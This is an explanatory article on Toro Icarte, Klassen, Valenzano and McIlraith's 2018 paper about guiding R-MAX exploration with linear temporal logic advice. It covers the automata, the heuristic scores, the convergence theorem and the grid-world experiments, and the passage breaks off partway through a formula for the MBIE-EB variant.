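# Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning: the 2018 paper by Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith

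## Exploration, and what the paper means by advice

*Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* is a twelve-page paper about using advice to guide a computer program that learns by trial and error. Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Q. Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila A. McIlraith, of the University of Toronto, presented it at the Canadian AI conference in May 2018, and Springer published it in the proceedings. A person recommends behaviour in a formal language that can express time and order, and the program uses the recommendations to decide what to try first, while remaining free to try everything else.

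The same four authors presented an earlier, shorter version, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, at a conference on reinforcement learning and decision making at the University of Michigan in June 2017. Nathaniel Daw's call for papers invited extended abstracts, and the authors later described their contribution as preliminary and non-archival.

### Why exploration is costly

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that learns) takes actions, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward after each action. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. It also has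 a discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1), which sets how much later rewards count. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward.

The paper's running example is a grid with walls, a key, some nails and a locked red door. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and a move fails only if a wall or the locked door blocks it. The agent picks up the key by stepping on it and can enter the door's square only while holding the key. Each action earns a reward of −1, except that stepping onto nails earns −10 and reaching the red door with the key earns +1000 and ends the episode (one run from the starting square). Under a good policy, the agent therefore takes a short route to the key and then to the door, stepping on few nails.

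An agent that knew the function p could work out an optimal policy without moving at all. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Then

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q\*(s′, a′)

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′, the sum runs over all next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Solving these equations gives a value for every state and action, and the optimal policy takes the action with the highest value in each state. The difficulty in reinforcement learning is that the agent knows neither R nor T. Model-free methods learn a policy without estimating them. Model-based reinforcement learning estimates both and then plans with the estimates.

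The estimating is just counting. In the slides for the talk that Toro Icarte and colleagues gave on 11 May 2018, the estimated reward for an action in a state is the average of the rewards it has produced there so far, and the estimated probability of reaching s′ is the share of tries that ended in s′:

R̂(s, a) = (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n(s, a)  T̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) is how many of those tries led to s′. If "right" has moved the agent right in eight of ten tries, the estimate is 0.8. The talk used a version of the grid where moves fail with probability 0.2, so the agent needs many tries to get a good estimate. In the paper's grid, moves never fail at random, so one try is enough.

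Counting doesn't determine which actions the agent should take while it collects the counts. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) proposed an optimistic answer in *R-max*. Their agent starts with a complete but made-up model of the world, in which every action in every state gives the maximum possible reward, Rmax, and leads with certainty to an imaginary extra state where the agent keeps receiving that reward. The agent computes the best policy for this model, follows it and records what happens. Until it has tried an action in a state often enough, that pair counts as an unknown transition. The agent then marks the pair as known, replaces the assumed outcome with the frequencies it has observed, and computes a new policy.

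An R-MAX agent always does what looks best in its model, so it never has to decide whether to explore or to exploit what it knows. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that an agent acting this way either earns close to the best achievable average reward or has a good chance of learning something about an unknown transition. The number of steps required grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the accuracy required, and the time T it takes for a good policy's average reward to settle.

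A polynomial number of tries can still be enormous. The proof requires at least (4NT·Rmax/ε)³ tries before a pair becomes known, where N is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 100 states, a T of 100 and an error of a tenth of the maximum reward, that is more than 6 × 10¹⁶ tries for each pair. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead treat the threshold as a parameter C, a whole number that can be as low as 1.

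Even at C = 1, R-MAX has to explore a lot. When Rmax is big enough, the agent in effect walks to the closest unknown transition, tries it, and walks to the next, sweeping outward from where it starts. A grid of 25 by 50 squares has up to 5,000 combinations of square and move. The door behaves differently for an agent with the key, so the state has to include whether the agent holds it, which doubles the figure to 10,000. The agent steps on the nails too. Plain R-MAX does not generalise from one nail to another, or even from one side of a nail to the next. Stepping onto the same square from the left and from above are separate unknown transitions, and the agent expects the maximum reward from each until it has tried it. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a rival algorithm called V-MAX, complained that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because its early exploration in each state is random.

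Some exploration is unavoidable because, as Brafman and Tennenholtz point out, an agent without prior knowledge cannot conclude that an action is good until it has tried the others and compared them. The 2018 paper addresses this by supplying some prior knowledge in a form that a person would find natural to give.

### Advice and hard constraints

People learning a new task explore, but they also listen to others. Toro Icarte suggests on his web page that machine learning may fall short of human performance partly because researchers define problems in a way that leaves the learner to work everything out from observation. He and his co-authors want agents to have access to advice as well, which they define as a recommendation about behaviour. Like everyday advice, it may be suboptimal, may not apply everywhere, and may contain mistakes. The agent receives it before its first action.

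The paper's definition is narrower than some others in the field. A 2021 survey by Najar and Chetouani, which *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes, counts as advice any teaching signal a teacher can send a learner without performing the task. That includes much of the praise and correction given during learning, which Toro Icarte and colleagues treat separately.

The most important contrast in the paper is between advice and a hard constraint, which is a rule that removes behaviours from consideration. In the running example, the instruction "get the key, then go to the door" is sound because the red door opens only to an agent with the key, but it is incomplete because it doesn't mention the nails or the route. If the door were already unlocked on some other map, the best policy would be to go straight to it. An agent that treats the instruction as a hard constraint cannot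 consider that policy, however much experience it gains. An agent that treats it as advice wastes some time going to the key first, but it can still try the direct route and learn that it is better.

"Avoid nails" fails even more easily as a hard constraint. The penalty is 10 for stepping onto nails and 1 for an ordinary step, so crossing a single nail is better whenever the way round would take ten or more extra steps. A person who gives this advice probably has no exact figure in mind and would not object to the shortcut. A hard constraint would forbid it, and if nails filled the only corridor to the door, the agent could not finish.

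The argument is good, but it depends on mistakes doing little harm. Toro Icarte and colleagues open their paper by observing that exploration in the real world can be unsafe. Yet their agent is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, which they prove for deterministic environments, only because it eventually tries every transition it can reach, including those the advice warned against. On a grid, this loses the agent a few points of reward. Where one wrong step would wreck a robot, a person would want the advice to be a hard constraint, even at the risk of losing the best policy. The 2017 version of the paper lists combining advice with hard constraints among its plans for future work.

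### Earlier ways to instruct a learner

The idea of a program that can take advice is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1958) proposes an "advice taker", a program that people would improve simply by telling it things in a formal language. McCarthy observed that people instruct a machine mainly through a sequence of imperative sentences, but instruct another person mainly through declarative sentences that describe the situation, with a few imperatives to say what they want. The advice taker was to be instructed in the second way. The order of declarative sentences matters less, and the person giving them needs to know less about the machine's current state. The program was to work by deduction, drawing conclusions from premises and acting when a conclusion was a command. The proposal did not include learning from trial and reward.

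Toro Icarte and colleagues find that most reinforcement learning work described as advice concerns feedback and critique. With feedback, a person watches the agent and rewards or scolds it as it acts. With critique, the person reviews a stretch of behaviour and proposes better actions for some of the states in it. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treat a person's judgements as direct labels on the policy, and report that their method copes with infrequent and inconsistent feedback. Such methods respond to what the agent has already done, so a person cannot use them to describe a plan for a whole episode before it begins.

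Toro Icarte and colleagues credit Maclin and Shavlik with the first system for advice given in advance. That description fits only loosely, because in Maclin and Shavlik's *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996) an observer watches the learner and can make suggestions at any time during training. The observer writes them in a small programming language, the system builds them into the neural network that estimates the value of each action, and further learning refines them. A typical rule tells a game-playing agent to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The language also has loops. A sample in lecture notes from Kansas State University (2000) has the agent push and move east repeatedly until pushing is no longer possible. In McCarthy's terms these are imperatives, and they name the agent's basic moves. Toro Icarte and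 colleagues object that a person may know that the agent should eventually get the key without knowing which moves will get it there. They write that it is "unclear" how to express such advice as recommended actions. A programmer could perhaps approximate it with enough rules and loops, but would have to work out much of the route for the agent.

In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (2017, online 2016), Krening, Harrison and colleagues asked people to explain in ordinary English how to play a Mario Bros. game. They then used software that detects positive and negative sentiment to sort the sentences into advice and warnings, with about 85% accuracy. Each piece of advice became a pair of an object and an action, such as "coin, jump right". The agent follows a pair a set number of times in each situation involving that object, for example the first 25 times it sees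 a coin to the northeast, and then relies on its own experience. It can therefore recover from deliberately bad advice, so the 2018 paper's method was not the first to tolerate errors in advice. However, a pair such as "door, move right" cannot express the condition that the agent should have visited the key first.

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) give the learner a policy sketch for each task, which is a short ordered list of named subtasks, without telling it what the names mean. Making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood", so the learner trains one component for that name and uses it in both tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that a sequence of subgoals is a poor way to express much ordinary advice. The agent can never finish "avoid nails" and move on to another subgoal. "Get the cookies" is a set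 of subgoals, but to write it as a sequence the adviser has to impose an order that doesn't matter.

The authors made this comparison themselves, and it concerns what a person can express in each language. They did not run any of the rival systems on their grids. Greater expressiveness also doesn't necessarily make a system easier to use. Andreas and colleagues could fairly answer that a sketch takes very little effort to write, whereas the 2018 method needs a vocabulary tied to the states of the world and a rough estimate of how far each action leaves the agent from making a statement true.

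For that extra work, Toro Icarte and colleagues gain a language in which "eventually", "always" and "and then" have exact meanings. The language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds such terms to ordinary logic. In their conference slides, they claim to be the first to propose using LTL to advise reinforcement learners. The claim is narrow, since other researchers had already used LTL formulas in MDPs to state safety rules as hard constraints.

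## How a sentence of advice becomes a ranking of actions

An LTL formula such as "eventually get the key" doesn't mention moves, so the agent needs a way to turn the formula into a preference for stepping right or up. Toro Icarte and colleagues fix a vocabulary, write the advice in it, and translate the formula into automata that track an episode's progress through the advice. They then score each action by a rough estimate of how soon it could bring further progress.

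### A vocabulary tied to the grid

The vocabulary is a signature, Σ = ⟨Ω, C, arity⟩. Ω is a finite set of predicates, C is a finite set of constants (names for things), and arity gives the number of constants each predicate takes. The grid world needs only one predicate, *at*, which takes one constant, and each object has its own constant, such as key1 or door1. Putting a constant into the predicate gives a ground atom, such as at(key1), which is true or false in any given state. A literal is an atom or its negation.

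The labelling function L determines which atoms are true in each state s. For example, at(key) is true exactly when the agent and the key are on the same square. Since there are finitely many atoms, the label L(s) can be written as a row of ones and zeros. The agent has L from the start.

This vocabulary has no word for carrying the key, so an adviser cannot write "if you have the key, go to the door". The adviser can instead recommend being at the door at some time after being at the key, which is equivalent here.

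### Adding time

LTL formulas combine atoms with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and two basic temporal operators, "next" and "until", from which "eventually" and "always" follow. Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for verifying reactive systems, programs that keep responding to their surroundings. Researchers usually interpret it over infinite sequences, but an episode on the grid ends, so the 2018 paper uses the finite version that De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, set out. In an episode whose last step is n, the operators have these meanings:

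| Formula | Symbol | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| next φ | ○φ | i is not the last step, and φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ is true at some step j between i and n, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 |
| eventually φ | ♦φ | φ is true at some step between i and n |
| always φ | □φ | φ is true at every step from i to n |

An episode satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. The two pieces of advice in the running example are

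♦(at(key) ∧ ○♦at(door))

□ ∀(n ∈ nails). ¬at(n)

The first means that the agent is at the key at some point and, because of the "next", at the door at a strictly later point. The second means that the agent is never at any nail. The sign ∀ ("for all") is an abbreviation. With three nails, it stands for "not at nail1 and not at nail2 and not at nail3". An adviser can give both pieces of advice by joining them with "and".

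The first formula is slightly weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't forbid an early visit to the door. An agent that visited the door, then the key, then the door again would satisfy it. The formula for "Stay away from the door until you are at the key" is ¬at(door) U at(key). On the paper's grid the lock enforces the order anyway, but in other environments an adviser would have to choose between the two formulas.

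The finite reading also changes what an adviser can sensibly ask for. De Giacomo and colleagues give a formula that requires a to happen at least once, b to follow every a, a to follow every b, and the two never to happen together. An infinite sequence can satisfy it by alternating between a and b forever, but a finite sequence can't, because the last a or b has nothing after it. If an adviser expressed "keep going back and forth between the two rooms" this way, no episode could fulfil the advice.

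### From formula to automata

During an episode, an agent needs to know which part of the advice it has yet to follow. In the paper, it tracks this with nondeterministic finite automata (NFAs), which can be in several states at once. Every LTL formula has an NFA that accepts a finite sequence of environment states exactly when the sequence satisfies the formula. The conditions on the NFA's edges, such as at(key), contain no temporal operators, so the agent can check them against the label of the square it has just reached.

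The automaton for the key and the door has three states:

- u0, the start, has a loop labelled "true" and an edge to u1 labelled at(key).
- u1 has a loop labelled "true" and an edge to u2 labelled at(door).
- u2, the accepting state, has a loop labelled "true".

At the start of an episode, the set of current states is {u0}, and it stays that way until the agent reaches the key because only the loop at u0 applies. At the key, the edge to u1 also applies, so the set becomes {u0, u1}. The automaton remains in u0 because the loop's condition, "true", holds on every square. Keeping both states allows either this visit to the key or a later one to be the visit that counts. When the agent then reaches the door, u2 is added to the set, and the episode has satisfied this part of the advice.

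"Avoid nails" gets its own automaton, with a start state v0, a loop at v0 and an edge from v0 to v1, both labelled "not at any nail". The paper's drawing also has a loop labelled "true" at v1, which looks like a mistake. With that loop, the automaton could move to v1 after one safe step, and the agent could then cross any number of nails without the episode being rejected. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave the loop out of their conference slides, which match the paper's text.

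Using separate automata keeps the number of states small. Baier and McIlraith developed the translation in *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (2006) for planning programs that already know what their actions do. A single automaton for n separate "eventually" goals has 2ⁿ states, one for each combination of goals achieved so far. Splitting the formula at its "ands" gives n small automata instead. One of the 2018 paper's test maps contains twelve cookies, so a single automaton for "get all the cookies" would need 4,096 states, while twelve two-state automata need 24 in total. Other kinds of formula can still produce very large automata in the worst case, but in Baier and McIlraith's tests on fairly natural goals, the number of states never exceeded the size of the formula.

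### When the agent goes against the advice

If the agent steps onto a nail, neither edge of the nail automaton applies, and the automaton's set of current states becomes empty. The paper calls this an NFA dead-end. The agent can no longer satisfy "always avoid nails" in that episode.

Baier and McIlraith point out that a planner can abandon a line of search when the set becomes empty, since no continuation will reach the goal. Doing the same here would turn the advice into a hard constraint. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead restore the set to what it was before the violation, so the advice still guides the agent away from the next nail. The automaton for the key and the door is unaffected, because each automaton has its own set.

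The same rule gives a reasonable result for advice that applies only once. One of the paper's examples of everyday advice is to turn out the lights before leaving the office, which an adviser could write as "not outside until the lights are out". An agent that walks out with the lights on empties the set. Once the rule restores it, the outstanding condition is again that the lights be out, so the agent's guidance is to go back and see to them. (The authors don't work through this case, but it follows from their rule.)

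The drawback is that the automata keep no record of violations. They do not distinguish an agent that has crossed ten nails from one that has crossed none, and after a reversion an accepting state no longer proves that the episode satisfied the formula. This is harmless when the automata only guide exploration, but it would matter to anyone using them to check whether the agent had followed the advice.

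### Estimating how far away a condition is

Knowing that at(key) is the outstanding condition doesn't help an agent that has no idea how to bring it about. The paper therefore assumes a background knowledge function, h_B(s, a, ℓ), which estimates how many further actions the agent will need to make the literal ℓ true if it takes action a in state s. The action a itself doesn't count towards the total. On the grid, the estimate is the Manhattan distance (horizontal plus vertical) with a small correction:

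h_B(s, a, at(c)) = |x_agent − x_c| + |y_agent − y_c| + Δ

Here Δ is −1 if the action points toward the object c, and +1 if it does not. If the agent is three squares to the left of the key, the estimate is 2 for "right" and 4 for "left". Walls don't affect the estimate, so "right" still gets 2 if a wall blocks the way. For the negation, the estimate is 1 if the action would put the agent on c, and 0 otherwise.

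The conditions on the edges can be more complicated than a single literal. A second function, h, extends the estimates to them. If h(ψ) is short for the estimate of a condition ψ in a given state and for a given action, then

h(ψ ∧ χ) = max(h(ψ), h(χ)) and h(ψ ∨ χ) = min(h(ψ), h(χ))

The minimum is natural for "or", since the agent needs only the easier of the two. If one key is four steps away and another is nine, "at key1 or at key2" is four steps away. The maximum for "and" is cruder, though familiar in planning. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, compare it with adding the estimates for each subgoal. Adding can overestimate, because work on one subgoal may also help with another. The maximum never overestimates, provided the individual estimates don't, but it is often less informative because it counts only the hardest subgoal.

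On the grid, h can be badly wrong. The condition "at key1 and at key2" requires the agent to be in both places at once, which is impossible if the keys are on different squares, yet h returns an ordinary number for it. An adviser who wants both keys fetched would avoid this problem by writing two separate "eventually" formulas.

### The guidance formula and the warning formula

Two formulas, which the agent recomputes as the automata change state, connect the automata to the estimates.

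The guidance formula collects the conditions that would advance the advice now. An edge from q to q′ is useful if q is not an accepting state and some path leads from q′ to an accepting state without going through q. This rules out loops, which make no progress. The guidance formula joins with "or" the conditions on all useful edges that leave a current state, in all the automata:

φ̂ = ⋁ᵢ ⋁ { β : (q, β, q′) is a useful edge of automaton i, and q is a current state }

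At the start of the example, the first automaton's only current state is u0, and its only useful edge is labelled at(key). Toro Icarte and colleagues give at(key) as the guidance formula in their slides. This follows from the definition only if the nail automaton contributes nothing, so v0 must count as an accepting state. That reading is sensible because an episode that has avoided nails so far satisfies "always avoid nails". If only v1 were accepting, the edge from v0 to v1 would be useful, the guidance formula would become "at the key or not at any nail", and every safe step would get a perfect score.

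The warning formula collects what must hold for the agent to avoid a dead-end. In each automaton, at least one edge out of a current state has to apply, whether or not it is useful. The conditions within an automaton are therefore joined by "or", and the automata by "and":

φ̂_w = ⋀ᵢ ⋁ { β : (q, β, q′) is an edge of automaton i, and q is a current state }

The first automaton always has a loop labelled "true", so it can never get stuck. The only remaining condition is "not at any nail", from the second automaton. The warning formula therefore describes the safe case, despite its name. The agent flags an action if h(s, a, φ̂_w) is not 0, which means h estimates that the formula will not hold immediately after the action. W is the set of flagged actions.

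Suppose the agent is at (0,0), the key is at (3,1) and there is a nail at (1,0). The key is four steps away. "Right" and "up" both point toward it and score 3, while "left" and "down" score 5. "Right" also lands on the nail, so the agent flags it. On a poster for the 2017 version, Toro Icarte and colleagues fold the flag into the score by adding 1,000:

| Action | Estimate for at(key) | Estimate for "not at the nail" | Flagged | Score with penalty |
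|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | 3 | 0 | no | 3 |
| left | 5 | 0 | no | 5 |
| down | 5 | 0 | no | 5 |
| right | 3 | 1 | yes | 1,003 |

"Up" ranks first. "Right" ranks last, below even the two moves that lead away from the key, but the agent can still choose it when nothing better is left to explore. From (0,1) the agent can go straight along the row, so following the ranking would bring it to the key in four moves, the same number as the route across the nail. The 2018 paper keeps the flags separate from the scores, which gives the same order as long as the penalty is larger than any distance on the map.

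### After the agent reaches the key

At the key the set of current states becomes {u0, u1}, and there are now two useful edges, one labelled at(key) and one labelled at(door). By the definition, the guidance formula is therefore

at(key) ∨ at(door)

and not at(door) alone, as one might expect. The automaton is still in u0, and the definition checks each current state separately without asking whether another has already got further.

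The paper doesn't discuss what follows from this, so the rest is inference. The result depends on where the key is once the agent has picked it up, which the paper doesn't specify. Say the door is at (8,1) and the constant "key" still refers to the square where the key was. An agent that has taken the key at (3,1) and moved one step toward the door, to (4,1), would then get a score of 0 for going back and 2 for going on. The guidance would favor moving toward the door only from (6,1) onward, where the door is closer than the key's old square. If the program instead treats a picked-up key as no longer on the map, at(key) drops out and the guidance points to the door, as the adviser intended.

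The effect cannot have been serious in practice, because agents given this advice in the paper's tests quickly learned to fetch the key and go to the door. The planner also applies the ranking only to unknown transitions, so any pull back toward the key would fade as the agent learned the squares around it.

### What the method presupposes

The adviser and the agent need a shared vocabulary, and someone has to write the labelling function that gives it meaning. This is easy on the grid, where at(key) only compares two pairs of coordinates, but a robot with a camera would have to recognise a key. Li, Chen and colleagues, including Toro Icarte, Klassen and McIlraith, study this problem for reward machines, the automata that define a task's reward, in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024). In their example, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot,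 but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. If it treats its best guess as correct, a single mistake puts its automaton in the wrong state, and the error carries into every later step.

An advice automaton would have the same problem. One false report of at(key) would add u1 to the set for the rest of the episode and draw the agent toward a door it could not open. The damage should be smaller, however, because the mistake would affect only the order of exploration, not the agent's estimate of the reward. The automaton would also still be in u0, so at(key) would stay in the guidance formula.

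Obtaining labels remains a bottleneck. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) observe that most methods for learning reward machines still assume a perfect labelling function, which they call a "key limitation". In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) object that a user has to write a new labelling function for each environment and task. They avoid this by using conditions on the raw observations as the labels of the automaton's edges. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to produce the labels from a small set of example episodes. They also learn from data a measure of progress toward each basic statement, which serves much the same purpose as the background knowledge function.

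That function is the most demanding of the three requirements. Toro Icarte and colleagues believe that for many applications a reasonable version should be fairly easy to write by hand or to learn, and it need not be accurate. But the version they wrote for the grid contains the coordinates of every key, door and nail. Because the agent already knows these locations, it can flag a nail it has never stepped on and head for the key before exploring any of the squares in between. Plain R-MAX has none of this information. An agent given the same advice without the coordinates would know to get the key but would have no reason to prefer one direction to another.

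## How the ranking steers exploration, and what the tests showed

Once the agent can score and flag actions, R-MAX needs only a small change.

### The changed rule

Plain R-MAX heads for the closest unknown transition. The agent that Toro Icarte and colleagues designed leaves out the flagged transitions and heads for the unknown one with the lowest guidance score. If several share the lowest score, it takes the closest. If it has flagged every unknown transition within reach, it goes to the lowest-scoring of those anyway. The full algorithm runs as follows:

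1. Mark every pair of state and action as unknown.
2. Choose a target by the rule above and plan a route to it through known transitions.
3. Take the next action, record the outcome and update the estimates. After C tries, the pair becomes known.
4. If the episode has ended, or no unknown transition is within reach, restart from the initial state.
5. After N actions in total, stop and compute the best policy for the learned model.

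The agent compares untried moves across the whole explored part of the map, not just the four moves available from its current square. It chooses an untried move with a score of 2 on the far side of the explored area over one with a score of 3 on its own square, so the explored area grows toward the key.

Walls slow the agent down but don't stop it from reaching the key. Suppose the key is three squares to the right and a wall fills the first square. "Right" scores 2, so the agent tries it, bumps into the wall and (with C = 1) need not try it again. The other moves score 4. If the agent goes up, "right" from the new square scores 3, and it can soon pass along the top of the wall and come down to the key. A dead end that opens away from the key takes longer to get past, because the agent tries the low-scoring moves inside it before it looks for a way round.

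The words "within reach" improve on the 2017 version, in which Toro Icarte and colleagues let the agent turn to flagged transitions only once every unknown transition was flagged. If nails fill the only corridor, the agent can't reach the untried, unflagged moves beyond them, so the older wording, taken literally, would leave it stuck in front of the nails.

### Why bad advice cannot prevent an optimal policy

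By Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper, every MDP with deterministic transitions has a number N₀ such that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy if N ≥ N₀.

The proof starts from the fact that in a deterministic world, one try shows exactly what an action does in a given state, so every known transition in the model is correct even with C = 1. A route through known transitions therefore always brings the agent to its target, where it uses up one of the remaining tries. There are finitely many state-action pairs, so whatever order the advice puts the trips in, the agent eventually runs out of unknown transitions it can reach. It then has an exact model of everything it could encounter and can compute an optimal policy.

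Toro Icarte and colleagues give no value for N₀, but their argument implies an upper limit. A shortest route visits no state twice, so each trip takes at most |S| actions, where |S| is the number of states. With |A| actions per state, the agent needs at most C·|S|·|A| tries, so N₀ is at most C·|S|²·|A|, however bad the advice. For a 25 by 50 grid with one key, the limit is 25 million actions, far more than the roughly 20,000 the authors allowed in their test on such a grid.

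The paper's pseudocode needs a small fix before the theorem applies to it. It computes a new plan only when the agent arrives in a state that the old plan doesn't cover. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is, so it keeps following the old plan into the wall forever. The actual implementation presumably replanned after each new discovery.

### What the guarantee costs

Under Theorem 1, the advice "avoid nails" only delays when the agent steps onto nails. An agent can step onto a nail on open ground from four sides, with or without the key, which makes eight transitions. It has to try all eight before the proof's conclusion holds.

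Other algorithms face the same difficulty. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) similarly finds that an agent guaranteed to become optimal must try everything, and calls this a "fundamental negative result" for safe exploration. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the usual exploration guarantees assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Toro Icarte and colleagues don't need that assumption because their agent can always start a new episode. After a fatal mistake on the grid, it returns to the start and keeps what it has learned.

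An agent that must not make such mistakes needs a different rule. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the agent starts with a set of states known to be safe. It tries a new action only if every outcome it can't rule out is in the safe set, which grows as it learns. Such an agent may never find the best policy. The 2018 method allows mistakes so that the agent can still find the best policy, so the paper's example of advice about potholes in a road suits the method only if the vehicle can survive hitting one.

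### Environments with chance

In 2017, Toro Icarte and colleagues claimed that the agent was also guaranteed to converge to a near-optimal policy in random environments, regardless of the advice, and cited the original R-MAX paper. In 2018, they said only that they expected this, and called for further investigation.

They had reason to be more careful, because Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof relies on the R-MAX agent following the best policy for its optimistic model. Rewards in that model are never lower than in the real world, so an agent that receives much less reward than the true optimum must have had a substantial chance of reaching an unknown transition. An agent that chooses its targets by guidance score follows a different policy, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

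If the top-ranked target lies across a slippery ledge that the agent crosses only once in a million attempts, the advised agent would keep trying the ledge, because the ranking doesn't account for those odds. Plain R-MAX does, and may explore elsewhere first. The advised agent would probably learn everything eventually, but perhaps not within a polynomial number of steps.

### The test on the nail map

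Both experiments in the 2018 paper use deterministic grids and the distance estimates described earlier. The authors wrote six pieces of advice, some of which they also combined:

| Advice | Formula | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Get the key | ♦at(key) | nail map |
| Get the key and then go to the door | ♦(at(key) ∧ ○♦at(door)) | nail map |
| Go to every nail | ∀(x ∈ nails). ♦at(x) | nail map |
| Avoid nails and holes | □ ∀(x ∈ nails ∪ holes). ¬at(x) | both |
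| For every key, get it and then go to a door | ∀(k ∈ keys). ♦(at(k) ∧ ○♦∃(d ∈ doors). at(d)) | random maps |
| Get all the cookies | ∀(c ∈ cookies). ♦at(c) | random maps |

Every 100 training steps, Toro Icarte and colleagues computed the best policy the agent could derive from its current model, ignoring unknown transitions, and measured the reward that policy earned. They rescaled rewards so that 1 was the reward of the best policy found on the map. The scores therefore measure the policy the agent has learned, not its performance while learning, so stepping on a nail during training has no effect on the score beyond using up a step. This choice is odd because the paper begins by discussing the danger and expense of real exploration.

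The first experiment used a 25 by 50 version of the running example. The plots show the median of 20 independent trials for each piece of advice. Agents with advice quickly found a policy that followed it, then improved slowly until they reached an optimal policy. Worse advice led to worse early policies, but even agents told to go to every nail recovered.

Plain R-MAX started poorly but reached an optimal policy sooner than agents told to get the key, or to get the key and then go to the door. Toro Icarte and his colleagues describe this as a trade-off between learning the model quickly, by exploring nearby areas, and moving toward the states that the advice recommends. Exploring outward from the start covers a whole map efficiently, since the next unknown transition is usually close. An agent that hurries to the key and the door leaves areas unexplored and has to go back to them. Some of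 those areas may contain the way around the nails, which the agent needs for the best policy.

Which of the two a user prefers will depend on how many steps the agent can take. If it has only a few thousand, a decent route to the door is more useful than a thorough map of the squares around the start. This kind of advice is a hindrance when the grid is small and steps are unlimited.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also take the experiment as evidence against hard constraints. They note that the first policy learned from "get the key and then go to the door" followed the advice in the fewest possible steps but lost reward on the nails. The example doesn't quite support their conclusion, because the best policy on this map also gets the key and then goes to the door, so a hard constraint would not have excluded it. The lost reward shows the danger of treating advice as the whole task, to be completed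 as fast as possible. An unlocked door, or a corridor that nails block completely, would have tested the claim about constraints better.

### The random maps

For the second experiment, the authors generated ten maps at random. Each has four rooms of 25 by 25 squares in a row, connected by doors. The agent starts in the upper left corner of the first room, and the red door is on the far wall of the last room. Nails, holes and walls each had a one in nine chance of occupying any given square. Every room also has a key and three cookies. A cookie gives a reward of +10 and disappears when the agent reaches it, while a hole gives -1,000 and ends the episode. The authors ran five trials of 50,000 training steps on each map for each piece of advice.

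Plain R-MAX never reached the last door. Advice to get every key and then go to a door didn't help enough either, because the agent always fell into a hole before reaching its target, and each fall sent it back to the first room. This is unsurprising, since if one square in nine is a hole, a path of 25 squares chosen without regard to holes has only about a 5% chance of missing them all.

"Avoid nails and holes" gave better results on its own. This advice sets no goal, so it should leave the guidance scores equal and make the agent explore outward like plain R-MAX, except that it avoids hazards until it has no safe moves left. The best results came from combining it with the advice about keys and doors, with or without the cookies, because the warnings kept the episodes going while the other advice guided the agent.

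The cookies help to explain why plain R-MAX did so badly. Since each one disappears, the state must include which of the twelve are left, which gives 4,096 possibilities. R-MAX treats a square it explored with twelve cookies on the map as unexplored when eleven remain. Excluding walls and holes, there are roughly 30 million combinations of square, move and remaining cookies, before counting keys and doors. An agent can try only a tiny fraction of them in 50,000 steps. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees nothing about these runs, and the score of 1 represents the best policy anyone found, which need not be optimal.

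Toro Icarte and colleagues noted in 2017 that the agent still had to turn the advice formulas into moves and cope with advice that did not suit the situation. For example, an agent can head for a cookie just beyond a wall when it has no way into the next room yet.

### A version for unreliable moves

The published experiments include no randomness, but the authors showed some results with randomness on their 2017 poster and in their 2018 talk. For these they used a different algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with an exploration bonus), which Strehl and Littman introduced in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008). MBIE-EB gives every action a bonus of β/√n(s, a), where β is a constant and n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, rather than drawing a sharp line between known and unknown transitions.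 After four tries, the bonus is half what it was after one. Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, the agent acts in a clearly suboptimal way on only a polynomial number of steps.

Toro Icarte and colleagues added advice through a weight α between 0 and 1. Before the agent has tried an action, its value is

Q̂(s, a) = (1 − α) · Rmax / (1 − γ) − α · ĥ(s, a)

where ĥ is the guidance score, plus a large penalty if the agent has flagged the action. After that, the agent computes

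Q̂(s, a) = (1 − α) · R̂(s, a) − α + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q̂(s′, a′) + β / √n(s, a)

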